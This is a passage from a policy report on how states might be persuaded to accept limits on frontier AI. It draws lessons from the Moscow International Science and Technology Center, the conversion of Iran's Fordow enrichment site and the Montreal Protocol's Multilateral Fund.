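If the United States and China agreed to stop exporting their most capable AI systems, their customers would be in India's position. Some of them could build their own systems, and an agreement that rewarded only the exporters would give them a reason to start.

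## The Moscow science centre for former weapons researchers

The International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research and provided them with equipment and foreign colleagues. A shared AI institution might offer similar benefits, but the ISTC's donors did not ask Russia to stop its own weapons research in return. Russia left the centre when it no longer needed the help.

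The idea for the centre came from a fear that unpaid scientists would sell their skills to states such as Iran or North Korea. In February 1992 the US Secretary of State, James Baker, visited Chelyabinsk-70, one of the two Soviet nuclear weapons laboratories. David Hoffman, a journalist who was there, recalls in Arms Control Wonk's *Brain Drain* (2010) that the staff gave Baker a long list of civilian products they could make if they had investors. Three days later Baker and President Yeltsin announced the centre, and in November the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia signed the founding agreement.

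The centre took more than another year to open. Its first director, the American Glenn Schweitzer, found one unpaid assistant and a representative of the Russian security service waiting for him in Moscow. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Glenn Schweitzer's Interview* (2018), he says that the Russian parliament nearly blocked the plan. Scientists at Sarov, the other nuclear weapons laboratory, had first opposed the centre as an intrusion but then pleaded for it, and Schweitzer thinks it might have failed without them. The agreement took provisional effect in March 1994.

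### How a project got its money

GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) describes how projects were selected. Scientists wrote a proposal and sent it through their institute to their own government. The government had to approve it and certify which team members had worked on weapons. The centre forwarded approved proposals to the donors, who each made their own selection. American officials reviewed about 1,000 proposals a year from the Moscow centre and a sister centre in Kyiv. They judged the science, looked for military uses and normally rejected proposals if fewer than half the team members were senior weapons scientists. They turned down a proposal for a rocket to launch several satellites at once because it could also have launched several warheads.

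The donors' representatives on the governing board then decided together what to fund. Before the board's meeting in March 2001, the State Department reviewed 148 proposals and found 92 that met its criteria, but paid for only 31.

The centre paid scientists directly into their personal bank accounts after checking their institute's quarterly reports. A senior weapons scientist received $20 to $22 a day, tax free, when the average Russian wage was about $4 a day. The institute could claim no more than 10% of a project's cost for overheads. Staff from the centre visited each project at least once and interviewed the scientists in confidence, and auditors from the US Defense Department checked a sample of American-funded projects.

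Between 1994 and March 2001, the Moscow centre's projects received $283 million. The United States provided about 45% of it, the EU 35% and Japan 13%. By 2009 the total had reached $836 million, and 73,152 scientists had received grants, according to Hoffman.

Most of those scientists worked for the centre only part of the time. In 2000, three-quarters of the senior scientists on American-funded projects at the two centres worked on them for 100 days or fewer, and only 207 of 6,544 worked 200 days or more. By then the two centres had employed about 21,000 senior scientists, according to GAO. Estimates of how many there were when the Soviet Union collapsed range from 30,000 to 75,000, so the centres had reached between 28% and 70% of them.

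### What scientists said they would do

Deborah Yarsike Ball, an analyst at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin, surveyed more than 600 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 institutes. Half of the scientists had received Western grants, 12% had applied and been refused, and 38% had never applied. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* summarises a lecture that Ball gave on the results in December 2004.

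About 21% of the scientists would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their fields, including 12% of those with Western grants and 25% of the rest. With half the sample in each group, the last two figures would average 18.5%, not 21%, so at least one of the three is probably a statistical estimate or leaves some respondents out. Scientists with Western grants were also less willing to go than those with only Russian grants. Contact with foreign colleagues may explain this difference, or Western grants may have paid better.

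Older scientists, women and people living in or near Moscow were less willing to move. Experience of weapons research made no difference. A majority of those surveyed favoured controls on weapons researchers' right to work abroad, and 61% agreed that Western grants and contracts had encouraged Russian scientists to do more non-military work.

Ball concluded that "the programs work". *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) also judged them successful overall, but warned that policymakers still had to address the fifth of scientists who would consider such a move.

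A badly paid chemist might tell an interviewer she would consider working in Iran without ever looking for a job there, while someone already negotiating with Tehran would have good reason to say no. The question was also about working in one's own field, which need not involve weapons. Evidence of what scientists actually did is more useful but harder to collect. In *Book Review*, Fedchenko (2012) discusses a history of these programmes by the political scientist Sharon Weiner, who found that the feared mass exodus "never occurred". She also found that a significant minority of experts considered selling their knowledge a proper way to earn more. A few such people could do a lot of damage, so a low percentage is only partly reassuring.

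The gap between 12% and 25% may also overstate what the grants achieved. Scientists who won them had impressed Western reviewers and often had Western collaborators, so they probably had better prospects in Europe or America and less interest in North Korea to begin with. Refused applicants would be a fairer comparison because they also wanted to work with the West, but there were only about 70 of them, and the 25% figure combines them with people who never applied.

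The survey has two further weaknesses. The State Department's programme for the science centres funded it to evaluate the programme's own work. The Ministry of Atomic Energy kept the researchers out of its institutes, so the survey missed the people who designed nuclear weapons. However, some nuclear and missile scientists said in a Carnegie study, reported by RFE/RL, that they would like to work outside Russia.

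### Scientists and the state

Even if the grants halved the number of scientists willing to leave, they were aimed at individual scientists, whereas an agreement on frontier AI has to change what governments do. There is little evidence that the centre changed Russian policy. The Wilson Center's announcement of Schweitzer's book, *Containing Russia’s Nuclear Firebirds*, credits the centre with influencing the nonproliferation policies of Russia and its neighbours. But scientists remained free to do weapons research for their institutes on their other working days. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) reports that, according to officials at the centre, the aim had never been to end all such work.

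The Russian government also controlled who could apply. Four biological weapons institutes under the Ministry of Defence never submitted a proposal, although American officials were particularly unsure of Russia's intentions in that field. GAO's *Biological Weapons* reports that, according to American officials, Iran and other countries had stepped up their efforts since 1997 to obtain expertise from former Soviet biological weapons institutes.

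Russia meanwhile built a nuclear power plant for Iran at Bushehr. The Moscow Times' *Kremlin quits 1bln aid for weapons program* reports that Congress objected in 2008 when it discovered that some institutes receiving American aid were working on the plant. Grants could give physicists an alternative to working for Iran, but they did not stop the Russian government from selling Iran a reactor.

Scientists might have passed the centre's influence on to politicians. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates* recalls that leading Soviet physicists helped persuade their government to support the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests, and that by 1986 half the Politburo had trained and worked as scientists or engineers. By 2010 veterans of the security services and wealthy businessmen held much of the power. A plea from Sarov had helped to save the centre in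 the 1990s. In 2010 Yevgeny Avrorin, who had been scientific director at Chelyabinsk-70 during Baker's visit, urged the government not to abandon the centre, but the government left anyway.

As with the space station, the scientists' goodwill did not extend to the government. In AI, such goodwill would help mainly if the biggest danger were engineers moving to a state outside the agreement.

### Russian suspicions

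Russian critics accused foreigners of using the centre to steal the country's best ideas and brightest scientists. The National Research Council's committee heard this from several institute heads and officials in 1996, although most of the people it met supported the centre.

The accusation was somewhat plausible. Foreign governments read the research plans of former weapons teams and learned from the certificates of weapons experience who had built what. American-funded projects had a Western collaborator, and Pentagon auditors visited some of the institutes. Schweitzer says he kept away from American intelligence agencies because being caught working with them would have destroyed the centre, but he accepts that the Russians may have suspected him anyway. Kevin Ryan, a retired American general at Harvard, told The Moscow Times that the Russian security service and the FBI had both long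 worried about scientists letting secrets slip on joint projects, and that the Russians considered the risk higher.

Donors and hosts also meant different things by brain drain. The committee thought that scientists with grants were less likely to emigrate, "except, perhaps, to Europe or the United States". Emigration to the West was harmless to Washington, but it meant that a Russian institute lost its best people to a richer competitor. The grants may have slowed this loss too, since laboratory officials in Russia and Ukraine later told American auditors that foreign money had helped them keep staff who might have left for the West.

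The payment system caused a separate grievance because scientists were paid directly, so institute directors could not decide who received what. According to Fedchenko, Weiner documents this complaint from the time of the centre's creation, along with concern about foreign influence over Russian security and scientific priorities. Direct payment protected the money from dishonest managers, and one grateful recipient told the committee that the "ISTC is not corrupt!" If donors had given directors control, they would almost certainly have lost much of their assurance that the money was reaching weapons scientists.

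### American suspicions

Many Americans suspected that they were subsidising a rival. The Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* traces the argument to 1991, when opponents of aid to the Soviet Union said it would free Moscow's money for new weapons. Supporters replied that the United States was protecting itself. In 1995 American newspapers suggested that the centre's grants might be supporting weapons research. The National Research Council's committee found no evidence of this.

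The complaint could still be valid despite that finding, because a grant for civilian research can help keep a weapons institute open. The centre supplied 10% to 50% of the budget at some of the institutes the committee visited. American reviewers considered the risk that the grants would sustain institutes that might otherwise have cut back their research.

A similar US Energy Department programme provides better evidence. Bellona (2008) reports that officials at ten Russian and Ukrainian institutes told American auditors that the programme had helped them recruit and retain younger scientists. About 15% of the Russian participants were born in 1970 or later, too late to have worked on Soviet weapons. The programme was meant to find other work for Soviet weapons scientists, but it had started to train the institutes' next generation. The Moscow centre's emphasis on senior scientists partly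 protected it from this, but about half of the people on its American-funded projects were juniors and technicians.

Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, told The Moscow Times that the centre's support for weapons institutes had probably undone whatever good the centre did. Ryan replied that these institutes posed little threat to the United States compared with the programmes of Iran and North Korea. They disagreed mainly about which danger was worse. As long as the scientists stayed in their old jobs, donors who kept them away from Iran also kept Russian weapons institutes staffed. The alternative was to move them into civilian companies, but the committee found that the centre had only limited success in helping Russian science adapt to a market economy.

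A shared AI institution would face the same problem if it paid researchers who stayed at their national laboratories. An engineer could spend three months a year on the institution's safety projects and the other nine building a frontier model.

### Russia withdraws

By the end of the 2000s, Russia had almost $500 billion in currency reserves. Hoffman's sources told him that the Russian side pressed hard at the December 2009 board meeting for a statement suggesting that the centre had done its job. The board agreed to say that the scientific communities of the former Soviet Union had "regained much of their potential". On 11 August 2010, President Dmitry Medvedev signed a decree to withdraw Russia from the centre and gave no explanation. Sergei Kislyak, the ambassador to Washington, who had negotiated the centre's creation, later told The Moscow Times that "the mission has been accomplished".

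The money had become trivial for the Russian state. NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)* records that the centre awarded $25.5 million in 2010 to more than 11,000 scientists, or less than $2,400 each. Hoffman suggested that Moscow might also see the centre as a humiliating reminder of the years when the country "hit rock bottom".

Russia took five years to leave because it hosted 342 of the centre's 448 current projects. It promised to let projects funded before the decree go ahead once the export committee of Rosatom, the state nuclear company, had approved them, according to ISTC's *Statement of the 52nd Governing Board*. The foreign ministry formally announced the withdrawal in a diplomatic note of 13 July 2011, according to ISTC's *Statement of the 54th Governing Board*. At the end of 2012 the board was still asking Russia to let institutes keep donated equipment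 without paying tax or customs duty on it.

The Astana Times' *ISTC to be Headquartered at Nazarbayev University in 2015* reports that Kazakhstan offered to host the centre. The Moscow office closed after 15 July 2015 and the secretariat moved to Astana, while records of the work in Russia went to Russian archives (ISTC's *Withdrawal of the Russian Federation from the Agreement*). The centre has since trained biosafety specialists in Central Asia and worked with nuclear regulators in Africa. It survived Russia's withdrawal by finding new recipients, although its founders had created it mainly for Russia.

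Donors can lose interest as well. In January 2026 the United States announced it was leaving the sister centre in Kyiv, along with 65 other international organisations that Secretary of State Marco Rubio called "anti-American, useless, or wasteful". Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center that kept Soviet weapons scientists* (2026) reports that American representatives had attended the board meeting that approved the centre's funding four months earlier. A government asked to accept lasting limits on AI would have reason to wonder how long the benefits would last.

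### Would equal partnership have kept Russia in?

Schweitzer argues in his book that the donors should have changed their approach as Russia recovered, instead of continuing to treat it as a recipient. In his interview, he regrets that the governing board had a European chair and no Russian co-chair. He says the title of co-chair would have carried no extra power, but Russians would have valued the recognition. He also noticed on later visits that few senior Russians took part.

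Some evidence supports his view. Russia had a seat on the board and could block any project on its territory, but the funding countries chose among the proposals. The PIR Center, a Russian think tank, quoted an analyst who said that Russia could not reverse its withdrawal but did not rule out joining a new organisation built from a reformed ISTC. That suggests Moscow disliked the terms more than the idea of cooperation. Russia has also remained in the International Space Station, where it is a partner.

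However, a co-chair would not have settled Moscow's other complaints. Directors would still have lost control of the money, and the security services would still have worried about espionage. Equality might even have made the espionage problem worse, since an equal partner could have asked for access to American weapons laboratories in return. WMD Junction adds that coordinating Russia's participation had become a burden for Rosatom, which by then was competing with the donors' nuclear companies for reactor sales. The Kremlin was also phasing out other foreign aid programmes at about the same time.

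The comparison with the space station is also weaker than it looks, because the station's partners kept cooperating out of need for each other. Equal status in the Moscow centre would have given Russia more prestige, but by 2010 the centre supplied little that Russia could not buy for itself.

Equal partnership would probably have made the departure slower and less resentful, but is unlikely to have prevented it. Schweitzer is a knowledgeable witness, but he left in 1994 and says he is not the best person to explain the end. He had expected the centre to last about ten years, and thinks its founders should have planned from the start how to close it.

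An AI institution could not plan to close in the same way if the limits were meant to last. It would also lose its appeal to countries as they became rich enough to fund their own researchers, which is when they would be closer to being able to host a frontier system. The institution could ask these members to pay more and could give them a larger say, but it would also need to offer something they still could not build or buy alone.

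## Iran's Fordow site as a research centre

The 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six other countries required Iran to stop enriching uranium at Fordow, an underground plant near the city of Qom, and turn the site into an international research centre. Iran's government gave up sensitive work there and received an offer of scientific cooperation in its place. That is closer to what a shared AI institution would ask of governments than the arrangement at the Moscow science centre, which paid individual scientists but did not restrict the government's weapons work. Iran kept to the Fordow arrangement for almost four years, but sanctions relief was probably the main reason.

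### A small plant under a mountain

Enrichment can produce reactor fuel or, if taken further, bomb material. A plant turns uranium into a gas and spins it in centrifuges, fast-rotating cylinders that separate the lighter uranium-235 atoms from slightly heavier ones. Each centrifuge changes the mixture very little, so engineers connect many in a series called a cascade. The centrifuges can produce weapons-grade uranium much sooner if they start with uranium that is already partly enriched.

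Iran told the IAEA about Fordow in September 2009 and began operating it in December 2011. Khlopkov (2025), in *The JCPOA and the Role of Scientists*, describes a plant 80 metres underground, ringed by anti-aircraft batteries, with room for 2,976 centrifuges. The Federation of American Scientists' *Figuring Out Fordow* concludes that the plant was far too small for commercial use, which raised suspicion of a military purpose, but also too small to be of much use to a weapons programme. Khlopkov cites estimates that Fordow would need one to four years to produce enough material for a single bomb from natural uranium.

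Western governments worried about Fordow mainly because it was hard to bomb. The Washington Institute notes that the weapon most likely to reach its centrifuge halls was a 30,000-pound American bomb that only the B-2 bomber can carry. In *Enrichment Freeze at Fordow Key to Progress in Iran Nuclear Talks* (2012), Slavin argued that freezing enrichment there was the best way to reassure the negotiating powers that Iran could not rush to build a nuclear weapon.

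### What the agreement required

The negotiators nearly deadlocked over Fordow. Iran had invested too much in the plant to accept losing it completely, while Western governments insisted on no enrichment there. According to Khlopkov, these governments also rejected a research-only facility if the research included testing advanced centrifuges.

Russia suggested that Iran use some of Fordow's centrifuges to make stable isotopes, which would keep the machines running without uranium. Stable isotopes are non-radioactive forms of elements such as xenon and have uses in nuclear medicine. A Russian plant at Zelenogorsk in Siberia had enriched uranium since 1964 and produced stable isotopes since 1971.

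*Annex I*, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives the detailed terms. For 15 years, Iran would do no uranium enrichment or related research at Fordow and keep no nuclear material there. It could leave 1,044 of its basic IR-1 centrifuges in one wing, with 348 making isotopes in partnership with Russia and 696 standing idle and supplying spare parts. Iran would move the remaining machines into monitored storage at Natanz, its other enrichment plant, and inspectors could visit Fordow daily. Iran could continue to enrich uranium at Natanz, with 5,060 centrifuges for the first ten years and to no more than 3.67% for 15 years.

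Under EEAS's *Annex III*, the "nuclear, physics, and technology centre" would work on accelerator-based nuclear physics, nuclear astrophysics and isotopes. Iran would ask other countries for proposals and hold an international workshop to review them, aiming to start joint projects "within a few years". Elsewhere in Iran, cooperation could extend to fusion, neutrino astronomy and lasers for eye surgery.

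The deal offered Iran foreign partners and a respectable use for Fordow, but no budget or grant for the site. The annex did not commit any government to a particular project there, and the parties had to agree on each one. Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister who led the Russian delegation, said soon after the deal that the isotope project would run on a commercial basis with no outside funding, and would take several years to reach production.

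### What the partners began

Iran quickly made the changes required of it at Fordow. By 16 January 2016 it had stopped enrichment there, removed all nuclear material, reduced the centrifuges to the permitted number and disconnected two cascades from the uranium supply. In 2017 TVEL, a subsidiary of Rosatom, started modifying those two cascades to produce isotopes of xenon and tellurium.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and restored sanctions, although a waiver still allowed foreign companies to work at Fordow. A year later, Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits in stages. The Arms Control Association's *Iran Newly Breaches Nuclear Deal* reports that in the fourth stage, Iran restarted enrichment at Fordow on 9 November 2019. Iran used the 696 centrifuges that the agreement had left idle and said the other 348 would still make medical isotopes.

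Russia's TVEL halted its work at Fordow in December because traces of uranium gas from enrichment in the same room would make the isotopes unfit for medical use, according to World Nuclear News' *Russia suspends Fordow project in Iran*. Before work could resume, Iran would have to dismantle the enrichment cascades and clean the hall thoroughly. The United States had also just announced that the waiver would end on 15 December, and Ryabkov said American pressure had made the work difficult. Either the contamination or the American pressure could have stopped the project, and it is hard to say which did. The following July, Iran's ambassador in Moscow said the conditions for resuming were still not in place, according to Interfax's *Iranian ambassador notes absence of conditions to resume stable isotope work*.

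Iran could start enriching again within days because the agreement had left four cascades standing in a well-protected hall, with their equipment largely intact. Daily inspections would alert the world to a restart at once but could not prevent it. An AI agreement that converted a large data centre to medical research would have the same weakness, since the owner could go back to training frontier models on the chips at any time.

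### Sanctions relief and the research centre

The halt at Fordow was one of several conditions for sanctions relief. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation records that, before other governments waived nuclear-related sanctions in January 2016, the IAEA also had to certify that Iran had eliminated 98% of its uranium stockpile, removed more than 13,000 centrifuges and taken the core out of its Arak reactor. Iran received the relief as soon as it had met all the conditions. *Foregone Conclusion?* (Hoeller, 2025) points to a marked rebound in Iran's economic growth in 2016 and a recovery in its oil production, both before the research centre had produced anything.

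Ali Akbar Salehi, who headed Iran's atomic energy organisation and helped negotiate the deal, described its origins in an August 2015 interview translated by MEMRI, a group that monitors Middle Eastern media. He had sent the Americans four demands through Oman before secret talks with them began. In the interview he named three: recognition of Iran's right to enrich, closure of its case at the UN Security Council and a resolution of questions about possible past weapons work. He did not name scientific cooperation. Asked why he had persisted, he spoke of the hardship and pressure on the Iranian people.

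Iran's behaviour after 2018 is better evidence than anyone's recollection. When Iran restarted enrichment at Fordow in November 2019, Russian engineers were still working there, so Iran still had the one scientific benefit the site was providing. It had lost the economic benefit. Iran left Fordow until the fourth stage and tried to continue the isotope project alongside enrichment, which suggests that it placed some value on the project. But it may have left Fordow until late simply because enrichment there would alarm other governments most.

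### A concession both sides could defend

Ryabkov explained the isotope plan's appeal by saying that the Iranians had made large investments in Fordow, "so losing it completely would probably be hard for Tehran to accept". Under the plan, Western governments could tell their parliaments that no uranium would enter the plant, and Iran's leaders could tell their public that it had not closed.

In the calculation for the invented states, this kind of face-saving mainly reduces K, the disadvantages of accepting the limits, and adds little to E, the value of the benefits. It can still be decisive if the other terms have already brought a government close to agreement. Khlopkov thinks the dispute over Fordow might have blocked progress on everything else. If so, the centre helped to secure the agreement, though Iran would not have signed for the centre alone.

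This account depends on Russian testimony. Khlopkov interviewed Ryabkov, and his later slides repeat Ryabkov's point about Iran's investment, so their accounts are hardly independent. Ryabkov was also proud that the idea was Russian. A less flattering explanation is that Iran mostly wanted to keep centrifuges somewhere difficult to bomb, and the isotopes gave it a justification. The restart in 2019 is consistent with that, although Iran might also have valued both the machines and appearing not to have surrendered them.

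Iranian officials said little about what Iran stood to learn from the centre. Crisis Group reports that when the Russians stopped work, the spokesman of Iran's atomic energy organisation said that Iran could make stable isotopes without them, but that "politically speaking, it would be better if Russians stay with us". He had a motive to play down Iran's dependence on foreign engineers, but it is still telling that he presented their value as political. Salehi remembered Iranian opponents of the talks objecting that the Americans did not keep their commitments, an objection that better laboratories would not have answered. The Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, had told him much the same.

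Some American critics thought the approach too narrow. JINSA's *Iran Baseline Report* (2026), from a Washington group that favours close military ties with Israel, criticises both the 2015 agreement and Trump's later diplomacy for concentrating on known enrichment sites. Converting Fordow would not reassure anyone who feared that Iran had a hidden enrichment plant.

Iran reacted very differently in February 2026, when the American envoy, Steve Witkoff, offered free fuel for its research reactors if it gave up all enrichment. He later told reporters that the Iranians had called the offer "an assault on our dignity", and he concluded that they only wanted to enrich. Davenport (2026), in *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*, finds the refusal unsurprising. Iran regards enrichment as a sovereign right under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the offer came with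 no assurance of delivery. American fuel would have required a nuclear cooperation agreement that Congress could block.

Iran could accept isotope work in place of enrichment at Fordow because it was still enriching uranium at Natanz. Free fuel would only have been a consolation for losing the ability to enrich altogether. Similarly, a state that could host frontier AI might agree to turn its largest data centre into a joint laboratory if it could keep training models below the cap elsewhere. It would be much less likely to accept a joint laboratory as a replacement for its national programme.

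### A jointly owned enrichment plant

By May 2025 Fordow was a larger problem than in 2015. All six older cascades were operating, presumably including the two Russia had been modifying, along with seven of ten cascades of more advanced machines. Fordow and Natanz had together produced 408.6 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Khlopkov. The Institute for Science and International Security's *IAEA December 6 2024 Iran Update* (2024) had reported the IAEA's warning that the agency urgently needed more inspections to be sure of detecting any diversion in time.

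That month, negotiators discussed a consortium of countries in the region that would jointly own and run an enrichment plant. Its members would share the fuel, and foreign staff would presumably see what the plant was doing. Reports differed on who had proposed it. Iran International cited a New York Times report that Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, had proposed it, but Dawn quoted his ministry's denial. Axios' *U.S. gives Iran updated nuclear deal offer* (2025) reported that Oman had raised the idea and the United States had adopted it.

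Washington sent Iran a written proposal on 31 May. According to the Boston Globe's *US proposes interim step in Iran nuclear talks allowing some enrichment*, the United States would help Iran obtain power reactors and would negotiate the construction of plants for the consortium, and Iran would have to end all its own enrichment once it began to receive any of these benefits. A later Iran International report says Iran would also have received partial relief from sanctions on its oil exports, central bank and shipping. As in 2015, the offer included money as well as a shared facility.

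The two governments disagreed about where to put the plant. The United States wanted it outside Iran, but a senior Iranian official said a consortium inside the country might merit consideration while one abroad was "certainly doomed to fail" (Axios, *Iran could accept nuclear consortium on its soil, Iranian official says*, 2025). Iran had also said it would keep its own enrichment in any case (Ynet, *Iran open to regional nuclear consortium, but will maintain own uranium enrichment*). On 4 June Khamenei said stopping enrichment in Iran was "out of the question" (Sinaiee, *Island vibes?*, 2025).

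Location mattered because the host keeps the machines if the partnership breaks down. Iran showed in 2019 how quickly a host could return them to their old use, when it resumed enriching uranium at Fordow. Iran wanted the security of keeping the machines, which the United States wanted to deny it. The founders of a joint AI laboratory would face the same choice when they decided where to install the chips. In a dispute, the host could seize the equipment and leave the partnership, and a member with no data centre on its territory could lose all access to the chips.

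Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, while the talks were still going on, and American bombers then hit Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme, but the journalist David Sanger, speaking at the Aspen Security Forum's *A Turning Point for Tehran*, said Fordow and Natanz were out of operation, probably for a couple of years. Responsible Statecraft's *Let's make a deal* argued that the war had made a consortium the most promising way forward, but it did not settle where the consortium would be located.

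At a meeting in February 2026, Iran offered to suspend enrichment for several years and then resume it on a limited scale. The United States and Israel attacked less than 48 hours later, on 28 February. During the negotiations to end the war, Iran offered to send some of its highly enriched uranium abroad but refused to dismantle its facilities, according to Bloomberg's *Iran Makes New Offer on Uranium in Response to US, WSJ Says* (2026). A memorandum signed on 18 June gave Iran and the United States 60 days to agree on the nuclear programme and sanctions, but they failed to.

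By November Iran had hardened its position and refused to transfer any of its enriched uranium, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. Iran sent a new proposal through Qatar but would discuss it only after Washington had met seven demands (The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reviews mediators' proposals on nuclear program's future*). A week later Trump said the United States did not need a deal. Iran was still keeping inspectors out of the bombed sites, according to Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). On 5 December Araghchi said talks could resume if Washington was serious (Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026)). After two attacks in the middle of negotiations, Iran has even less reason to depend on a plant in another country.

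## Cash under the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. China and India refused to join until richer countries promised to pay for the switch away from these chemicals. Cash was a larger part of this offer than of most of the other offers in this report, so the treaty is the best test of how far money can persuade states to accept limits.

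The chemicals included chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and foam, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. The original treaty required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could wait ten years longer. The treaty recognised that they would need money and technology, but did not specify how they would get either.

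*Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger 2010) reports that industrialised countries, with less than a quarter of the world's population, consumed 88% of CFCs. But by 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India had four. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre 2000) cites an estimate that the two countries would account for a third of world consumption by 2008. China and India could have undone other countries' restraint, as could the potential hosts of frontier AI.

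India and China both argued that the countries that had caused the damage should pay to repair it. India also feared depending on foreign chemicals it could not make, and some Indians called the treaty "green imperialism". China's ministries disagreed, according to Zhao and Ortolano's *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*. The Ministry of Chemical Industry worried about its new factories, and the State Planning Commission thought China lacked the money and skills to replace the chemicals. The Ministry of Light Industry wanted to join, because treaty members would otherwise stop buying Chinese refrigerators made with CFCs. But the ministries agreed that China would not sign until the treaty guaranteed financial and technical help.

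### The London negotiation

China proposed an international fund at the members' first meeting, in Helsinki in 1989. It wanted industrialised countries to finance the whole fund and provide the more expensive substitutes free of charge. India wanted the technology itself, so that its own companies could make the substitutes. The United States at first opposed a fund, fearing it would set a precedent for other environmental problems.

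The members met again in London on 27–29 June 1990, and China and India attended as non-members. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher offered at least $9 million from Britain over three years, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. The final agreement similarly included an interim Multilateral Fund of $160 million for 1991 to 1993, with up to $80 million more as further countries joined, according to the UN Environment Programme's official record, *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). The terms did not name China or India, but the Programme's director had reminded the meeting that two of the countries that had not yet joined had over a third of the world's people.

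The fund would cover "all agreed incremental costs" of compliance, on top of existing aid. The amended treaty also recognised that developing countries' ability to comply depended on receiving the promised money and technology. A country that could not comply because this help had not arrived could notify the other members, who would not start proceedings against it while they considered its case. In the participation test, this reduces what a government stands to lose if the benefits never come.

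India's delegate said at the close that the new text met many of the developing countries' concerns, and China's delegate promised to recommend ratification. China ratified in June 1991. Hansard (1991), the record of the British parliament, reports that the members raised the fund to $200 million at the meeting where China announced it would join. India joined in June 1992, and that November the Los Angeles Times (1992) put the total at $240 million. The timing suggests the members had set aside about $40 million each for China and India.

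### How the fund pays

Incremental cost is the extra expense of complying with the treaty compared with carrying on as before. It can include new equipment, patents, retraining, research and the early closure of a factory. The fund also pays higher running costs for a limited period, and deducts any savings. Suppose a refrigerator factory needs $1 million of new equipment, and its new coolant costs $100,000 more a year but saves $40,000 a year in electricity. If the fund agreed to cover running costs for two years, the grant would be $1.12 million. That would leave the factory no worse off during those two years, without giving it a profit.

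A government applying for money first submits a country programme, which describes its use of the chemicals, the office in charge and the rules it plans. International agencies such as the World Bank then help prepare and carry out individual projects. The fund's secretariat reviews the proposals and sends back those it considers inadequate. Under the 1990 rules, the fund's Executive Committee had to approve any project costing more than $500,000. DeSombre reports that the committee rejected all the agencies' work programmes at its third meeting because they were confusing and overlapped.

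Seven donor countries and seven recipients sit on the committee, and the two groups take turns chairing it. The committee tries to reach consensus. If it has to vote, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group. With all 14 members voting, that means ten votes, at least four of them from each group, so four donors or four recipients can block a decision. The United States was to provide a quarter of the original $160 million but had only one vote.

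DeSombre thinks this rule helped convince each group that the other could not control the fund. At the Moscow science centre, by contrast, only the donors chose among the proposals.

### Payments and shortfalls

By 1999, the fund had disbursed $876 million to 110 developing countries, according to India Environment Portal's *Ozone protection*. By 2010, it had supplied more than $2.5 billion (Tieszen, 2010, in *The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund*). In 2016, members extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), powerful greenhouse gases used in cooling, and the fund now helps developing countries reduce those too.

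Donors have often paid late or less than recipients expected. France, Britain, Italy and the Netherlands were already behind on their payments by the end of 1992 (India Environment Portal's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines*). In December 1994 the treaty's fund was nearly $10 million short of what it needed for eligible projects. Zhao and Ortolano report that some experts thought donors slowed their payments once developing countries had ratified the treaty. *The phase continues* (1995), in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, reported that India had so far received just over $10 million of an expected $2 billion.

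Members agreed on a record $965 million for 2024 to 2026, according to NRDC's *Countries Agree on a Nearly Billion-Dollar HFC Phasedown Fund*. In November 2026, they agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, with $360 million in new contributions and $335 million carried over (Ozone Secretariat). The treaty's expert panel had estimated the need at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion (allAfrica, *Rwanda*, 2026). The carried-over money suggests that the gap partly reflects slow spending, not just a loss of donor interest.

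### Cash or trade restrictions

The treaty also threatened non-members with a loss of trade. Members had to ban imports of CFCs and halons from non-members starting in January 1990, and exports to them starting in January 1993. They were also preparing to ban imports of products containing these chemicals, such as refrigerators.

DeSombre argues that this threat was enough for countries that wanted to use CFCs but did not make them, because joining secured their supply. China and India could make their own, and might have formed a separate trading bloc with other countries outside the treaty. She credits the fund with persuading China and India to join. Zhao and Ortolano, who interviewed Chinese officials, call the fund China's "dominant incentive", but they also found that the ministries weighing membership were preoccupied with trade. China had other reasons to join, including its scientists'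 concern about the ozone layer and its wish to look like a responsible power.

India was more reluctant. According to Pfluger, its environment ministry considered the phase-out costly and unpopular, and thousands of small businesses did not want to change. Accepting foreign money was also controversial. Pfluger concludes that both countries joined mainly for money and technology, but that India also wanted to avoid trade sanctions.

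The timing supports the case for cash, since the 1987 treaty already contained the trade restrictions and neither country joined until after donors had created the fund. But the restrictions were only starting to take effect in 1990, and they became more damaging as membership grew. Another 17 countries joined in the year after the London meeting (UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*). The threat was therefore growing just as the money became available, and nobody tried the fund without the restrictions.

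Donors may also have paid less than developing countries could have demanded. *Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theoretic study, argues that these countries did not exploit their strong position in negotiating the payments.

### The part played by substitutes

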